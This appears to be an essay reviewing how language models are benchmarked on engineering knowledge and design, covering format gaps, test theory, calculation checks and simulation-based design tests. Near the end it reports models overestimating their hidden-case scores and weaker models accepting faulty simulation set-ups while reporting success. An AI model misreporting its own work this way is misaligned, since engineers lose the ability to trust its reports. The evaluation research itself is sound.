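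For example, a model might correctly explain that crews test a blowout preventer at low pressure because high pressure can push a seal tight and hide a small leak. On a multiple-choice question, the same model might pick the outdated test range of 200 to 300 psi over the current 250 to 350 psi. An engineer who had read only the explanation would have no reason to suspect this error.

One reason to expect this pattern is that texts repeat principles more often than exact specifications. Most introductions to well control explain why crews test the equipment, but far fewer give the pressure range. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that how widely a fact is covered matters a great deal even for leading models. They tested GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models did best on the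 facts people write about most, and better on recent events than on old ones. They did poorly in every year on lottery numbers, which get little lasting coverage.

The other reason is that an explanation can leave out a doubtful detail. A model that isn't sure of the range can write "at low pressure", but on a multiple-choice question it has to pick an answer. Students do this too. *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2016) cites a testing textbook that lists bluffing as a possible bias in written exams, alongside guessing in multiple choice.

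These reasons support a narrower claim than Wang and colleagues make. A model that never learned the range can neither pick it out nor state it when asked. The written question is easier only because it lets the model leave the number out. The gap would then show that models know principles better than details, but not that explaining facts and telling them apart are separate abilities. Evidence for separate abilities would be a model that states "250 to 350 psi" correctly when asked but still chooses another range or accepts a false one.

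Davidson and colleagues found something like this when they trained eight open-weight models on invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease, and then on a changed version of each fact. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked whether a given answer was correct, they answered yes to both the new answer and the old one. Nothing in the training text had indicated that the old answer was now wrong.

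Engineering rules change in much the same way. Newer texts give the current pressure range, older ones still circulate, and few texts say that the older range no longer applies. A model could therefore write the right range and still confirm the outdated one. Leading models show a milder version of the problem with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly music chart. They were worse at rejecting a wrong song for a given rank when it had held that rank the week before or after than when it was a random song from the top ten. Seeing both ranges side by side might still help a model choose the current one, but Davidson and colleagues didn't test this.

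### The case that the questions differ

PetroBench could show a large gap even if models had only one ability, because its written and multiple-choice questions mostly cover different facts at different levels of difficulty, and its written scores depend on more than accuracy. Other engineering benchmarks also don't ask the same questions in both formats. NuclearQAv2 uses separate questions for each format, and AECBench combines multiple-choice questions on terminology with long design documents. EPRI's rewritten questions come closest to a matched comparison, and models did worse on them without options.

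When each format uses different questions, either format can produce the higher score. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (Gabay, Maoz and colleagues, 2025) tested models on exams from Tel Aviv University, with different questions in each format. GPT-4o scored 56.7% on multiple choice and 46.7% on questions with short written answers, and Claude 3.5 scored 61.5% and 49.3%. These gaps are in the opposite direction to PetroBench's.

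The gaps also disappear after a correction for guessing. Random guessing would score 28% on average, and correcting for this lowers the multiple-choice scores to about 40% for GPT-4o and 47% for Claude, slightly below their written scores. But the written scores are very imprecise because Gabay and colleagues marked only half of those answers by hand. The published percentages imply that they hand-marked 15 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 25 points. The exams therefore can't support either reading.

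A model with a single, consistent body of knowledge can also score differently in the two formats. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) defines consistency using the example of the noble gases. A consistent model gives only valid answers when asked to name a noble gas, and when it judges answers, it accepts all seven gases and rejects everything else. Naming one requires less knowledge than judging every answer correctly. A student who has heard only of helium and neon can name a noble gas every time, but may get a question about xenon wrong.

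Written and multiple-choice engineering questions often test different knowledge. "Explain what can cause a kick" lets a model write about the causes it knows best, while a multiple-choice question tests the cause the examiner picked. The written score could be higher for that reason alone. A fair comparison needs questions with only one right answer, such as a limit in a current standard.

### What research on students adds

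Researchers have asked for decades whether written and multiple-choice exams measure the same thing. Messick (1991), in *Trait Equivalence as Construct Validity of Score Interpretation Across Multiple Methods*, asked whether two methods have enough in common to justify reading their scores as signs of the same trait.

The usual evidence is a correlation between students' scores in the two formats. Because measurement error lowers any correlation, researchers correct for it:

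$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between the two tests, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are their reliabilities, or how closely each test would agree with an equivalent version of itself. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.80 and correlate at 0.76, the corrected correlation is 0.95. A value close to 1 means both formats rank students the same way, apart from measurement error.

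In 2003, Michael Rodriguez published a synthesis of correlations between multiple-choice and written-answer scores. Schult and Sparfeldt report that its average correlation was close to 1 when both formats used the same question stems, and lower otherwise. This finding is useful for engineering benchmarks because it separates the effect of format from the effect of content. When the stems differ, a low correlation may only mean that the two tests cover different material.

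Individual studies also mostly find that format changes little about what questions measure. In *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977), 199 eighth-graders answered the same mathematics and reading questions in three formats. Only the written reading questions gave any evidence that format changed what was measured, and that evidence was weak. Bennett, Rock and Wang (1991), in *Equivalence of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, found that a single underlying ability was enough to explain results in both formats on a US school exam in computer science. But Schult and Sparfeldt also cite a study in which assuming a separate ability for each format fitted the results better, though the two abilities correlated at 0.74 to 0.94.

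These correlations don't depend on how high the scores are. If every student scores 20 points lower without the answer options, the correlation between the formats is still 1. Schult and Sparfeldt note that multiple-choice questions tend to be easier than equivalent written ones, even in studies that find the formats interchangeable as measures. Both formats could therefore measure one ability despite a 27-point drop like EPRI's, or a gap in the other direction. A change in the models' ranking when the same questions are asked in both formats would be better evidence for two abilities.

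Chandak and colleagues found such changes among 17 models, but they tested general science questions, and some of the models handled vague questions badly. EPRI's published scores are little help because all four models scored 88% on multiple choice with web search, and a correlation can't be calculated when all the scores are the same. On PetroBench, the rank correlation between multiple-choice and short-answer scores was near zero, but the two formats used different question stems.

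The design of the student research can be used with models, but its results may not hold for them. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get the definition wrong and also write bad haikus, so a teacher can infer a lot about the student's haikus from the definition. A model's mistakes may not be connected in this way.

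Mancoridis and colleagues tested this by asking seven models about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still misjudged whether something was an example of it about 27.5% of the time (reported as 0.55, on a scale where 1 is chance). They also failed 40% of tasks that involved producing an example and 40% of those that involved editing one.

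This is the best evidence that models can explain something and then fail to recognize it. However, some of the examples were hard. For the psychology concepts, models had to spot biases in Reddit posts, and a person who can define the sunk cost fallacy could misjudge some of those too. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025. Mancoridis and colleagues deliberately studied concepts, which have rules that apply to new cases. The test range for a blowout preventer is a single fact, with no rule to apply beyond it.

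*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) gives a milder interpretation of the same results. The abilities to explain a task, carry it out and find mistakes in it go together in people, though imperfectly, and are less integrated in models. A model's good explanation is therefore weaker evidence that it has the other two abilities, but it still reflects some understanding. This seems right, and it means that a test of explanations can't replace a test of specifications in engineering.

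### Do models agree with their own answers?

A more direct test is to ask a model a question and then ask it whether its answer is right. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, report that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" but "False" when asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false.

A model that always says "true" would pass a simple version of this test. Li and colleagues therefore had models write both a right and a wrong answer to some questions, then judge one of the two answers. For other tasks, the model had to choose between two answers in random order. A model that always gives the same reply then scores about 50%.

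GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time on average, but this varied widely by task. It was consistent 95.3% of the time on general knowledge questions and 62.0% on puzzles that required changing one number in an equation. The knowledge result suggests that even in 2023 a strong model rarely contradicted itself about facts it had just stated. Its answers could still be wrong, since a model that has learned only the outdated pressure range would be perfectly consistent about it. The wrong answers that GPT-4 wrote for itself may also have been easier to spot than an examiner's distractors. *RankAlign* (2025) argues that a model should be consistent about all possible answers, including ones it would never have written.

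Li and colleagues then trained an older model, Alpaca-30B, on its own consistent answers. Its consistency rose from 60% to over 90%, and both its answers and its judgements became more accurate, although the training used no answer keys. At least in that model, some of the gap between answering and checking arose because the model failed to use what it had already learned.

In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025), five newer models wrote true and false statements about films and later had to tell them apart. All were largely consistent, but none was perfect. GPT did best and DeepSeek worst.

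Models are also more likely to accept their own mistakes than those of other models. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a model that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 50% and 79% of its own. A test of factual discrimination should therefore use false statements written by experts, so that every model faces the same ones.

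Davidson and colleagues did something close to this with real facts. They asked each model an open question about a fact, then asked it to accept the correct answer and to reject a wrong one. On basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If the two judgements are independent, the results for each pair of statements are:

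| Accepts the true statement | Accepts the false statement | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 70.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.6% |
| No | No | 17.6% |
| No | Yes | 2.4% |

GPT-5.4 averaged 84% on the two kinds of statement, or 68% after correction for guessing, compared with 50% on the open question. It was thus better at telling facts apart than at producing them, the opposite of the pattern that Wang and colleagues infer from PetroBench. In the experiments with invented facts, models also learned to check a fact before they could produce it. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the invented facts much faster than the ability to check them. Raising the reasoning effort didn't close the gap in leading models.

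Reasoning tasks may differ. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models are much better at solving problems than at checking their own solutions, and that training them to solve problems doesn't improve their checking as much. Training them to check, however, made them better at solving. These results likely differ from those of Davidson and colleagues partly because the models had to judge their own work, which *Verification Mirage* found harder than judging others' work. Checking a long solution also requires more than recognizing a familiar fact.

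According to the best current evidence, models recognize more isolated facts than they can produce. The main exceptions are facts that have changed and facts whose wrong alternatives are very close to the truth, and engineering standards contain many of both.

### Recall and calculation in a mining course

Researchers can keep the format fixed and vary what the questions require. Arranz (2026), in *Human-Referenced Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this with 100 multiple-choice questions from an introductory course at the University of the Philippines. The instructors wrote the questions and never published them, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Some questions tested recall and understanding, while others required calculating or analyzing a scenario.

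Eight models answered each question three times, and Arranz compared their scores with those of 100 students. ChatGPT 5 averaged 79.0, Gemini 2.5 78.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 77.3. The students averaged 68.5, and ChatGPT 5 did better than about 84% of them.

Only ChatGPT 4.0 showed a significant difference between recall and calculation questions (p = 0.035). This is weak evidence, because eight independent tests have about a one in three chance of producing at least one significant result even if no model has a real difference. Arranz warns that the absence of a significant difference doesn't show that models do equally well on both kinds of question. If the questions were evenly split, a model that averaged 79% could score up to 16 points higher on one kind without the difference being significant.

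The study tests a different distinction from the one Wang and colleagues draw. Recall questions can cover general principles or exact rules, so a model that was good at principles and bad at rules might get an average recall score. The course's 14 questions on mining laws and recent developments probably involve more exact rules than its questions on, say, surface mining methods. Fourteen is too few for a reliable comparison, but the design would work with a larger bank whose makers label each question as a principle or a specification.

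To compare models, Arranz used McNemar's test, which also works for comparing two formats. It ignores the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If $b$ is the number that only the first model got right and $c$ the number that only the second got right, the statistic is

$$X^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the models are equally good, $b$ and $c$ should differ only by chance, and a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time. Based on each model's most common answer over three attempts, ChatGPT 5 got 79 questions right and ChatGPT 4.0 got 65. The reported p-value of 0.008 implies that ChatGPT 5 alone was right on 21 questions and ChatGPT 4.0 alone on 7, since $(21-7)^2/28 = 7.0$.

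### Asking about the same fact in every format

An experiment could test both readings by asking one model about the same 200 facts in every format. Each fact should have a single right answer in a current standard or textbook. For the low-pressure blowout preventer test, the questions would be:

- a short question that asks for the pressure range;
- a multiple-choice question with close alternatives, including the outdated range;
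- a true/false statement with the right range;
- the same statement with the outdated range;
- a request to explain how and why crews run the test, and to give the range;
- the same request without any mention of the range.

The model should answer each question in a new conversation, so that one answer can't help with another. That makes 1,200 questions, the same number as PetroBench. Markers would check only whether each explanation gives the right range, a wrong one or none, and ignore its style and depth. The two explanation requests would show how often the model leaves out a detail it could have stated, and how often it leaves out one it would have got wrong.

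Suppose that the explanations that had to include the fact and the multiple-choice answers gave these invented results:

| | Chose the right option | Chose a wrong option | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation stated the fact correctly | 110 | 34 | 144 |
| Explanation got it wrong or left it out | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| Total | 126 | 74 | 200 |

The model scores 72% on explanations and 63% on multiple choice. McNemar's test uses the 34 and the 16:

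$$X^2 = \frac{(34-16)^2}{34+16} = 6.48$$

The 9-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points and a p-value of about 0.011, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The model can both state and pick out the 110 facts in the first cell, so they give no evidence on whether these are two separate abilities. The 40 it got wrong both ways are mostly facts it doesn't know or for which it learned an outdated value. The answer key may be wrong for a few.

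The model explained 34 facts correctly but failed to pick them out in multiple choice, and Wang and colleagues' view depends on such cases. Engineers would first have to check that no distractor was also defensible and that the program had read the replies correctly. If the model mostly chose outdated values, it had probably learned both the old and the current ones. Rerunning the questions with the options in a different order would show which errors were stable.

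There is little sign here of recognition without recall. The model picked out 16 of the 56 facts that it couldn't state, but blind guessing among four options would produce about 14 right answers. Guessing also makes the test conservative. If the model had a single store of facts and guessed whenever a fact was missing, there would be about 14 facts that it picked out but couldn't state, and about 0 that it stated but didn't pick out. The actual counts were 16 and 34.

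If the numbers were reversed, at 16 and 34, the model would be recognizing facts that it can't state, as GPT-5.4 did with basketball scores. An even split of 25 and 25 would mean that the formats are equally hard overall, but that the model's success on a given fact still depends on the format. Some of the disagreements could be random variation, which researchers can measure by asking every question twice in the same format. With 50 disagreements, the split has to be at least 32 to 18 to be significant, so a test of 200 facts can show a gap of about 7 points. A gap as large as EPRI's or PetroBench's would be easy to detect.

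The true/false pairs add a check that the multiple-choice questions can't provide. A model should get credit for a fact only if it accepts the true version and rejects the false one. Blind guessing earns that credit 25% of the time, and always answering "true" never does. If a model accepts both pressure ranges, it has probably learned the old rule and the new one without learning which applies. If it rejects both, it may just tend to reject statements that contain numbers.

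Half of the 200 facts could be principles, such as why crews test at low pressure, and half could be exact specifications. If explaining facts is easier for the model than telling them apart, it should do better on explanations in both halves. If it does better only on explanations of specifications, the difficulty lies in close or outdated values. If that advantage disappears when the explanation must include the number, the model did better on written questions because it could leave numbers out.

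## Which scores say something about engineering work?

Asking about the same fact in every format would show what a model knows, but an engineering company mostly wants to know how well the model will do a job. In exam theory, a test has predictive validity if its scores predict performance outside the test, for example if people with higher marks on a driving exam later have fewer accidents. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) applies this idea to language models and rates a measure of ability by how well it predicts performance on related tasks. A drilling company could check a question bank this way by scoring ten models on it, having each draft well-control procedures, and seeing whether the models with higher scores made fewer mistakes.

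Benchmark scores can fail to predict performance on tasks that should require the same ability. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 models from six families on four popular commonsense benchmarks and on eight other tasks that should require common sense. Strong models tend to do well on everything, so they used unrelated benchmarks as controls. They also checked whether a relationship found in five families held in the sixth. The commonsense scores consistently predicted only a few of the eight tasks. Reworked versions of the benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order as the originals and predicted the tasks no better. Correcting the errors in an engineering question bank could likewise leave its scores no better at predicting performance on engineering work.

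### Do textbook problems predict open-ended ones?

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EngiBench*, tested 16 models on both kinds of problem. (Zhou also led the work on ElecBench.) Their bank has three levels, which they illustrate with drones:

- Level 1 needs one formula. A drone that draws 200 watts for 30 minutes uses 200 × 1,800 = 360,000 joules.
- Level 2 needs several steps but still has one right answer. Can a drone with an 8,000 mAh, 11.1-volt battery fly 6 km at 30 km/h, if it draws 180 watts on the flat second half and 20% more on the uphill first half? The flight takes 12 minutes and uses 21.6 + 18 = 39.6 watt-hours. The battery holds 88.8, so it can.
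- Level 3 is open-ended, such as designing a delivery drone system for a city that balances range, payload and cost.

Many of the Level 1 and 2 problems come from public benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, so models may have seen the answers in training. To find out why models fail, Zhou and colleagues had a language model rewrite each problem in three ways, and people checked the rewrites.

| Version | What changes | Level 1 average | Level 2 average |
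|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 82.9% | 66.6% |
| Perturbed | The wording, the numbers or both | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Knowledge-enhanced | The problem includes the formulas and constants | 85.5% | 68.6% |
| Math abstraction | Only the mathematics remains | 89.4% | 79.2% |

The 5-point drop on perturbed Level 2 problems is consistent with models having memorized answers to the original problems. Small models lost the most. Qwen2.5-7B fell by 11.4 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by 1.2. But the rewriting instructions also called for the answer to be "as difficult as possible", so some of the new problems may simply be harder.

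Models score much higher when the engineering is removed from a problem, which suggests that they struggle more with setting up a calculation than with doing it. In one sample problem, a platform 2 m wide sinks 1 cm into water under a 60 kg load, and the model has to estimate its length. The abstract version gives the expression 60 / (2 × 0.01 × 1,000), so the model only has to evaluate it.

For Level 3, Zhou and colleagues went through nearly 1,000 problems from student modelling competitions and kept the 43 that had official marking criteria. They turned the criteria into rubrics that give up to 10 points for each of four abilities: picking out the relevant information, applying engineering knowledge, making trade-offs and handling uncertainty. In one problem, weather stations share reports over radio links that work 80% of the time, and the network needs at least a 97% chance of success.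 One answer stopped after calculating that 3.2 of 4 reports would arrive on average, and its mean score was 1.25 out of 10. A report sent twice gets through at least once 96% of the time, and one sent three times 99.2% of the time, so the answer needed a plan for repeating messages.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the answers, and annotators with engineering backgrounds then corrected the marks. The corrected averages are close to the averages from people marking on their own. GPT-4.1, the best model, averaged 7.11 with the corrected marks and 7.21 with marks from people alone, so its lead doesn't come from marking its own work.

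The human baseline of 8.73 comes from award-winning competition entries and, for the reworded problems, from top students. Competition teams typically have several days, while the models answered in one go. The rubrics are also based on the criteria judges used to pick the winners. An ordinary engineer with an hour might well score below 8.73, so the gap of 1.6 points measures how far the models were from excellent work more than how they compared with typical work.

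Rewording the Level 3 problems hardly changed the scores, which averaged 5.37 before and 5.34 after. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models hadn't memorized the answers. I find this evidence weaker than the Level 2 test, because the rewording kept the numbers and the logic, so a model trained on a winning entry could still recognize the problem.

Models that did better on the structured problems in Levels 1 and 2 generally did better on the open-ended problems in Level 3. The clearest exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which did well on structured problems but scored 3.77 on the open-ended ones, second from last. On one problem it scored 0 for trade-offs because it didn't discuss any, while GPT-4.1 scored 7.5. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to weak high-level reasoning, but it could also come from a tendency to write short answers, which could be tested by asking explicitly for a discussion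 of trade-offs. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 did better on open-ended problems than their structured scores suggested.

The overall relationship also flatters the structured problems, because the 16 models range from very small to very large. A company usually chooses among a few strong models, whose scores are close together. If $r$ is the correlation across all models and $u$ is the spread of the strong models' structured scores divided by the spread of everyone's, the correlation among the strong models is roughly

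$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If $r$ were 0.8 (an invented value) and strong models were a third as spread out as the full set, $r'$ would be only 0.41. So a test that separates GPT-4.1 from a 7-billion-parameter model well can be little help in choosing between GPT-4.1 and Claude.

### Near-expert on one test, far below experts on another

Results are much more favorable on ERI, the bank of model-written questions across nine engineering fields. Naser and colleagues report that GPT-5 averaged 4.48 out of 5, Claude Sonnet 4 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 4.30. They call this near-expert performance, but they compared the models only with each other, not with experts.

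GPT-5 is newer than any model Zhou and colleagues tested, which could explain part of the difference. But two models took both tests. The table converts the scores to a 0–100 scale, counting ERI's lowest mark, 1, as 0.

| Model | ERI | EngiBench Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 | 43 |
| Best model on each test | 87 (GPT-5) | 71 (GPT-4.1) |
| Human baseline | – | 87 |

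The same models scored 20 and 13 points lower on EngiBench, and the two leaders are 16 points apart. Differences between the tests could therefore explain the whole gap, even if GPT-5 is better at engineering.

One reason is that many ERI questions ask for a definition or an explanation, and GPT-5 averaged 4.71 on definitions. Every model did worst on design questions, the type closest to EngiBench's Level 3. The source of the questions also matters. GPT-5 Mini wrote ERI's questions as self-contained problems, while the competition problems leave out information that the solver has to assume or estimate.

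ERI and EngiBench differ most in how answers are marked. Three LLM judges compared each ERI answer with a reference answer, also written by GPT-5 Mini, and gave it one overall mark from 1 to 5. An EngiBench answer earns points for specific elements and loses points for missing ones. An ERI score also depends on which judge marks it. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 0.41 points below the panel and Mistral Small 3 marked 0.29 above it, so GPT-5 would have scored roughly 4.1 with the first and 4.8 with the second. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, so ERI is more useful for comparing models than for measuring how good they are.

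Naser and colleagues looked for bad reference answers by counting the questions on which the leading models scored 3 or less, which were 1.7% of the total. Like PetroBench's search for wrong answer keys, this method misses any error that the models share with the reference. Naser and colleagues argue that the model that wrote the answers and the models they tested share no training pipeline, but that is hard to believe of two OpenAI models from the same family.

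### Checking each step of a calculation

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) avoids reference answers written by models. The benchmark consists of 150 templates, short programs that pick realistic values, write a problem, and calculate the answer and every intermediate quantity. A template for drilling fluid, for instance, might choose a density and a depth, then calculate the pressure and whether it exceeds the pressure in the rock. Three experts certified each template. The experts also rejected every defective template that the team had planted among the real ones.

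The current version covers models from 2026, each of which solved 15 versions of every template.

| Model | Final answers correct | Templates solved in all 15 versions | Correct answers with an arithmetic slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 90.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 86.7% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 72.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 51.3% | 23.2% |
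| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 31.3% | 14.7% |

The last column counts correct answers in which at least one result doesn't follow from the numbers shown with it. Experts confirmed about 90% of these flags. Models that show more of their arithmetic have more chances to make these errors, and many of the errors are presumably small, since the final answer was still right.

A right answer can also come from a wrong rule. A model might write that the pressure of drilling fluid depends on the length of the hole, when it depends on the vertical depth. In a vertical well the two are equal, so the answer is correct, but in a slanted well the rule would overstate the pressure. When Gull and colleagues paired 60 misstated rules with correct answers, their numerical checks caught none, and four LLM judges each caught at most about a third.

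GPT-5.4 gained 4.6 points from reasoning at medium effort, reaching 99.7% on a subset of the problems. With a Python interpreter, GPT-5.4 mini made fewer arithmetic errors, but its accuracy did not change noticeably.

### Testing the design itself

A written design can satisfy a rubric without working. One EngiBench answer, on scheduling the pens of a sheep farm, averaged 9.475 partly because it described a simulation of 1,000 scenarios, although the markers judged only the text. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EngDesign, a benchmark that runs the designs instead. It has 101 tasks in nine areas, from robotics to structures. The model returns its design as parameters or code in a fixed format, and a program tests it, often in the simulators that engineers use. Many different controllers can keep a tank at the right temperature, so the program checks properties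 such as how quickly the temperature settles.

The best model, OpenAI's o3, met all the requirements in 34.4% of its attempts, and GPT-4o did so in 15.7%. No model solved any of the five analog chip tasks. Results also varied between attempts. The most consistent model, o1, succeeded in all three tries on 62% of the tasks it solved at least once.

Guo and colleagues then gave four models the test results and let them revise their designs. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60% of a 71-task subset. Engineers revise designs too, but these models got feedback from the same tests that determined their final score, so part of the gain could come from fitting the designs to those tests.

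In the three models that Guo and colleagues examined, missing domain knowledge and broken constraints made up 59% to 67% of the errors, and arithmetic at most 9%. In EngTrace, by contrast, calculation slips were the most common cause of wrong answers for all four models that the experts examined. This difference is a good reason to doubt that calculation scores predict design skill.

The EngDesign models are from 2024 and early 2025, but similar tests now exist for much stronger ones. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, gave models 4 to 18 hours on each of 26 tasks in software, machine learning, science and physical engineering. The physical tasks include designing an electric aircraft and improving a program that sizes concrete buildings. If $r$ is a model's result, $b$ that of the starting solution and $c$ an estimate of the best attainable result, the score is

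$$\frac{r-b}{c-b}$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 54.6%, and GPT-6 Astra followed at 44.2%. These figures are low partly by design, because the team rejected tasks on which a leading model got two-thirds of the way to the ceiling. They say little about how the models would do on routine work.

Engineers can learn more from how designs scored on cases the models couldn't see. On average, designs scored 18 points lower on these hidden cases than on the ones the models had worked with, and the gap was 13 points in physical engineering. When asked to forecast their hidden scores, the models overestimated them by 21 points. A model's report that its design passed every check is therefore weak evidence that the design will hold up.

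Producing a valid design is also much easier than meeting its performance targets. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on designing physical devices, mostly optical components and circuits. GPT-6 Astra produced a valid design for all 16 open-ended tasks, but only two of the designs reached the required performance. Including ten tasks based on published devices, the best pass rate was 5 out of 26.

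Models also scored low on other tests that use engineering software. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) had seven models work in professional engineering software and checked the finished files automatically. The best model scored 44.7 out of 100, and only 3.6% of runs succeeded on tasks that required several programs. In *SimuVerity* (2026), where systems build working simulation models in Simulink, the best score was 42.86.

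These results allow a rough check of whether EngTrace scores predict OWE-Bench scores. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first of eleven models on EngTrace's final answers but scored 12.4% on OWE-Bench, tenth of fourteen. Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.1 points behind it on EngTrace, and its successor, Sonnet 5.5, scored 39.0% on OWE-Bench. Near-perfect scores on textbook calculations appear to be poor predictors of performance on long engineering projects.

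Scores on one design test are a better predictor of scores on another. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished in that order on both OWE-Bench and PhysDesignBench. This comparison covers only four models, and Opus and Sol were nearly tied on both tests, but the agreement is notable because most OWE-Bench tasks have nothing to do with optics.

### Matching the score to the use

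EPRI advises utilities to start with tasks where errors are easy to detect and have limited impact, such as drafting, summarizing and answering questions. It wants an engineer to review anything that affects safety, reliability or compliance. This seems right, and it implies that the score a company needs depends on what it uses the model for.

For a lookup assistant, the relevant score is accuracy on short open-ended questions, because engineers don't supply answer options when they ask for a pressure range. EPRI's models scored about 27 points lower on such questions than on multiple choice. Newer models should do better, but even 90% accuracy would be too low for looking up limits in a standard unless the assistant also shows its source. The source needs checking too, because a search could easily return the older US rule on blowout preventer tests instead of the current one. EPRI recommends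 testing the search separately from the model.

Rubric scores, such as those from ERI and EngiBench's Level 3, are most useful for choosing a drafting aid. They measure whether a model covers the points an expert would expect, and an engineer can correct the rest. A well-written answer can still contain a wrong number, so the engineer has to check every figure.

For calculations, EngTrace's results support using a leading model on standard problems with complete inputs. An accuracy of 98.8% still means about one wrong answer in 80. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved every version of 90% of the templates and made all its mistakes on the other 10%. A company should therefore test the calculations it uses, with several sets of numbers for each, and have someone check that the formula applies. Gull and colleagues say that their results don't support deploying models in safety-critical systems.

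Current scores support using models to propose designs for engineers to test, but no current score supports leaving a design decision to a model. Naser and colleagues rule out using ERI to claim compliance or safety certification, and even the simulation tests cover only the conditions their makers thought to simulate. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), a model changed about 1,650 values in the computer model of a magnesium stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. It reduced the strain measure it was optimizing by a third, using 15 simulations and $19 of model calls. A person still wrote the simulation set-up, because weaker models accepted faulty set-ups and reported success.

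Field trials would test these judgements directly. EPRI plans pilots in which member utilities build AI assistants into their daily operations, and intends to measure accuracy, trust and operational impact. Its public benchmarking site lists the pilots as the next phase but has no results from them yet.
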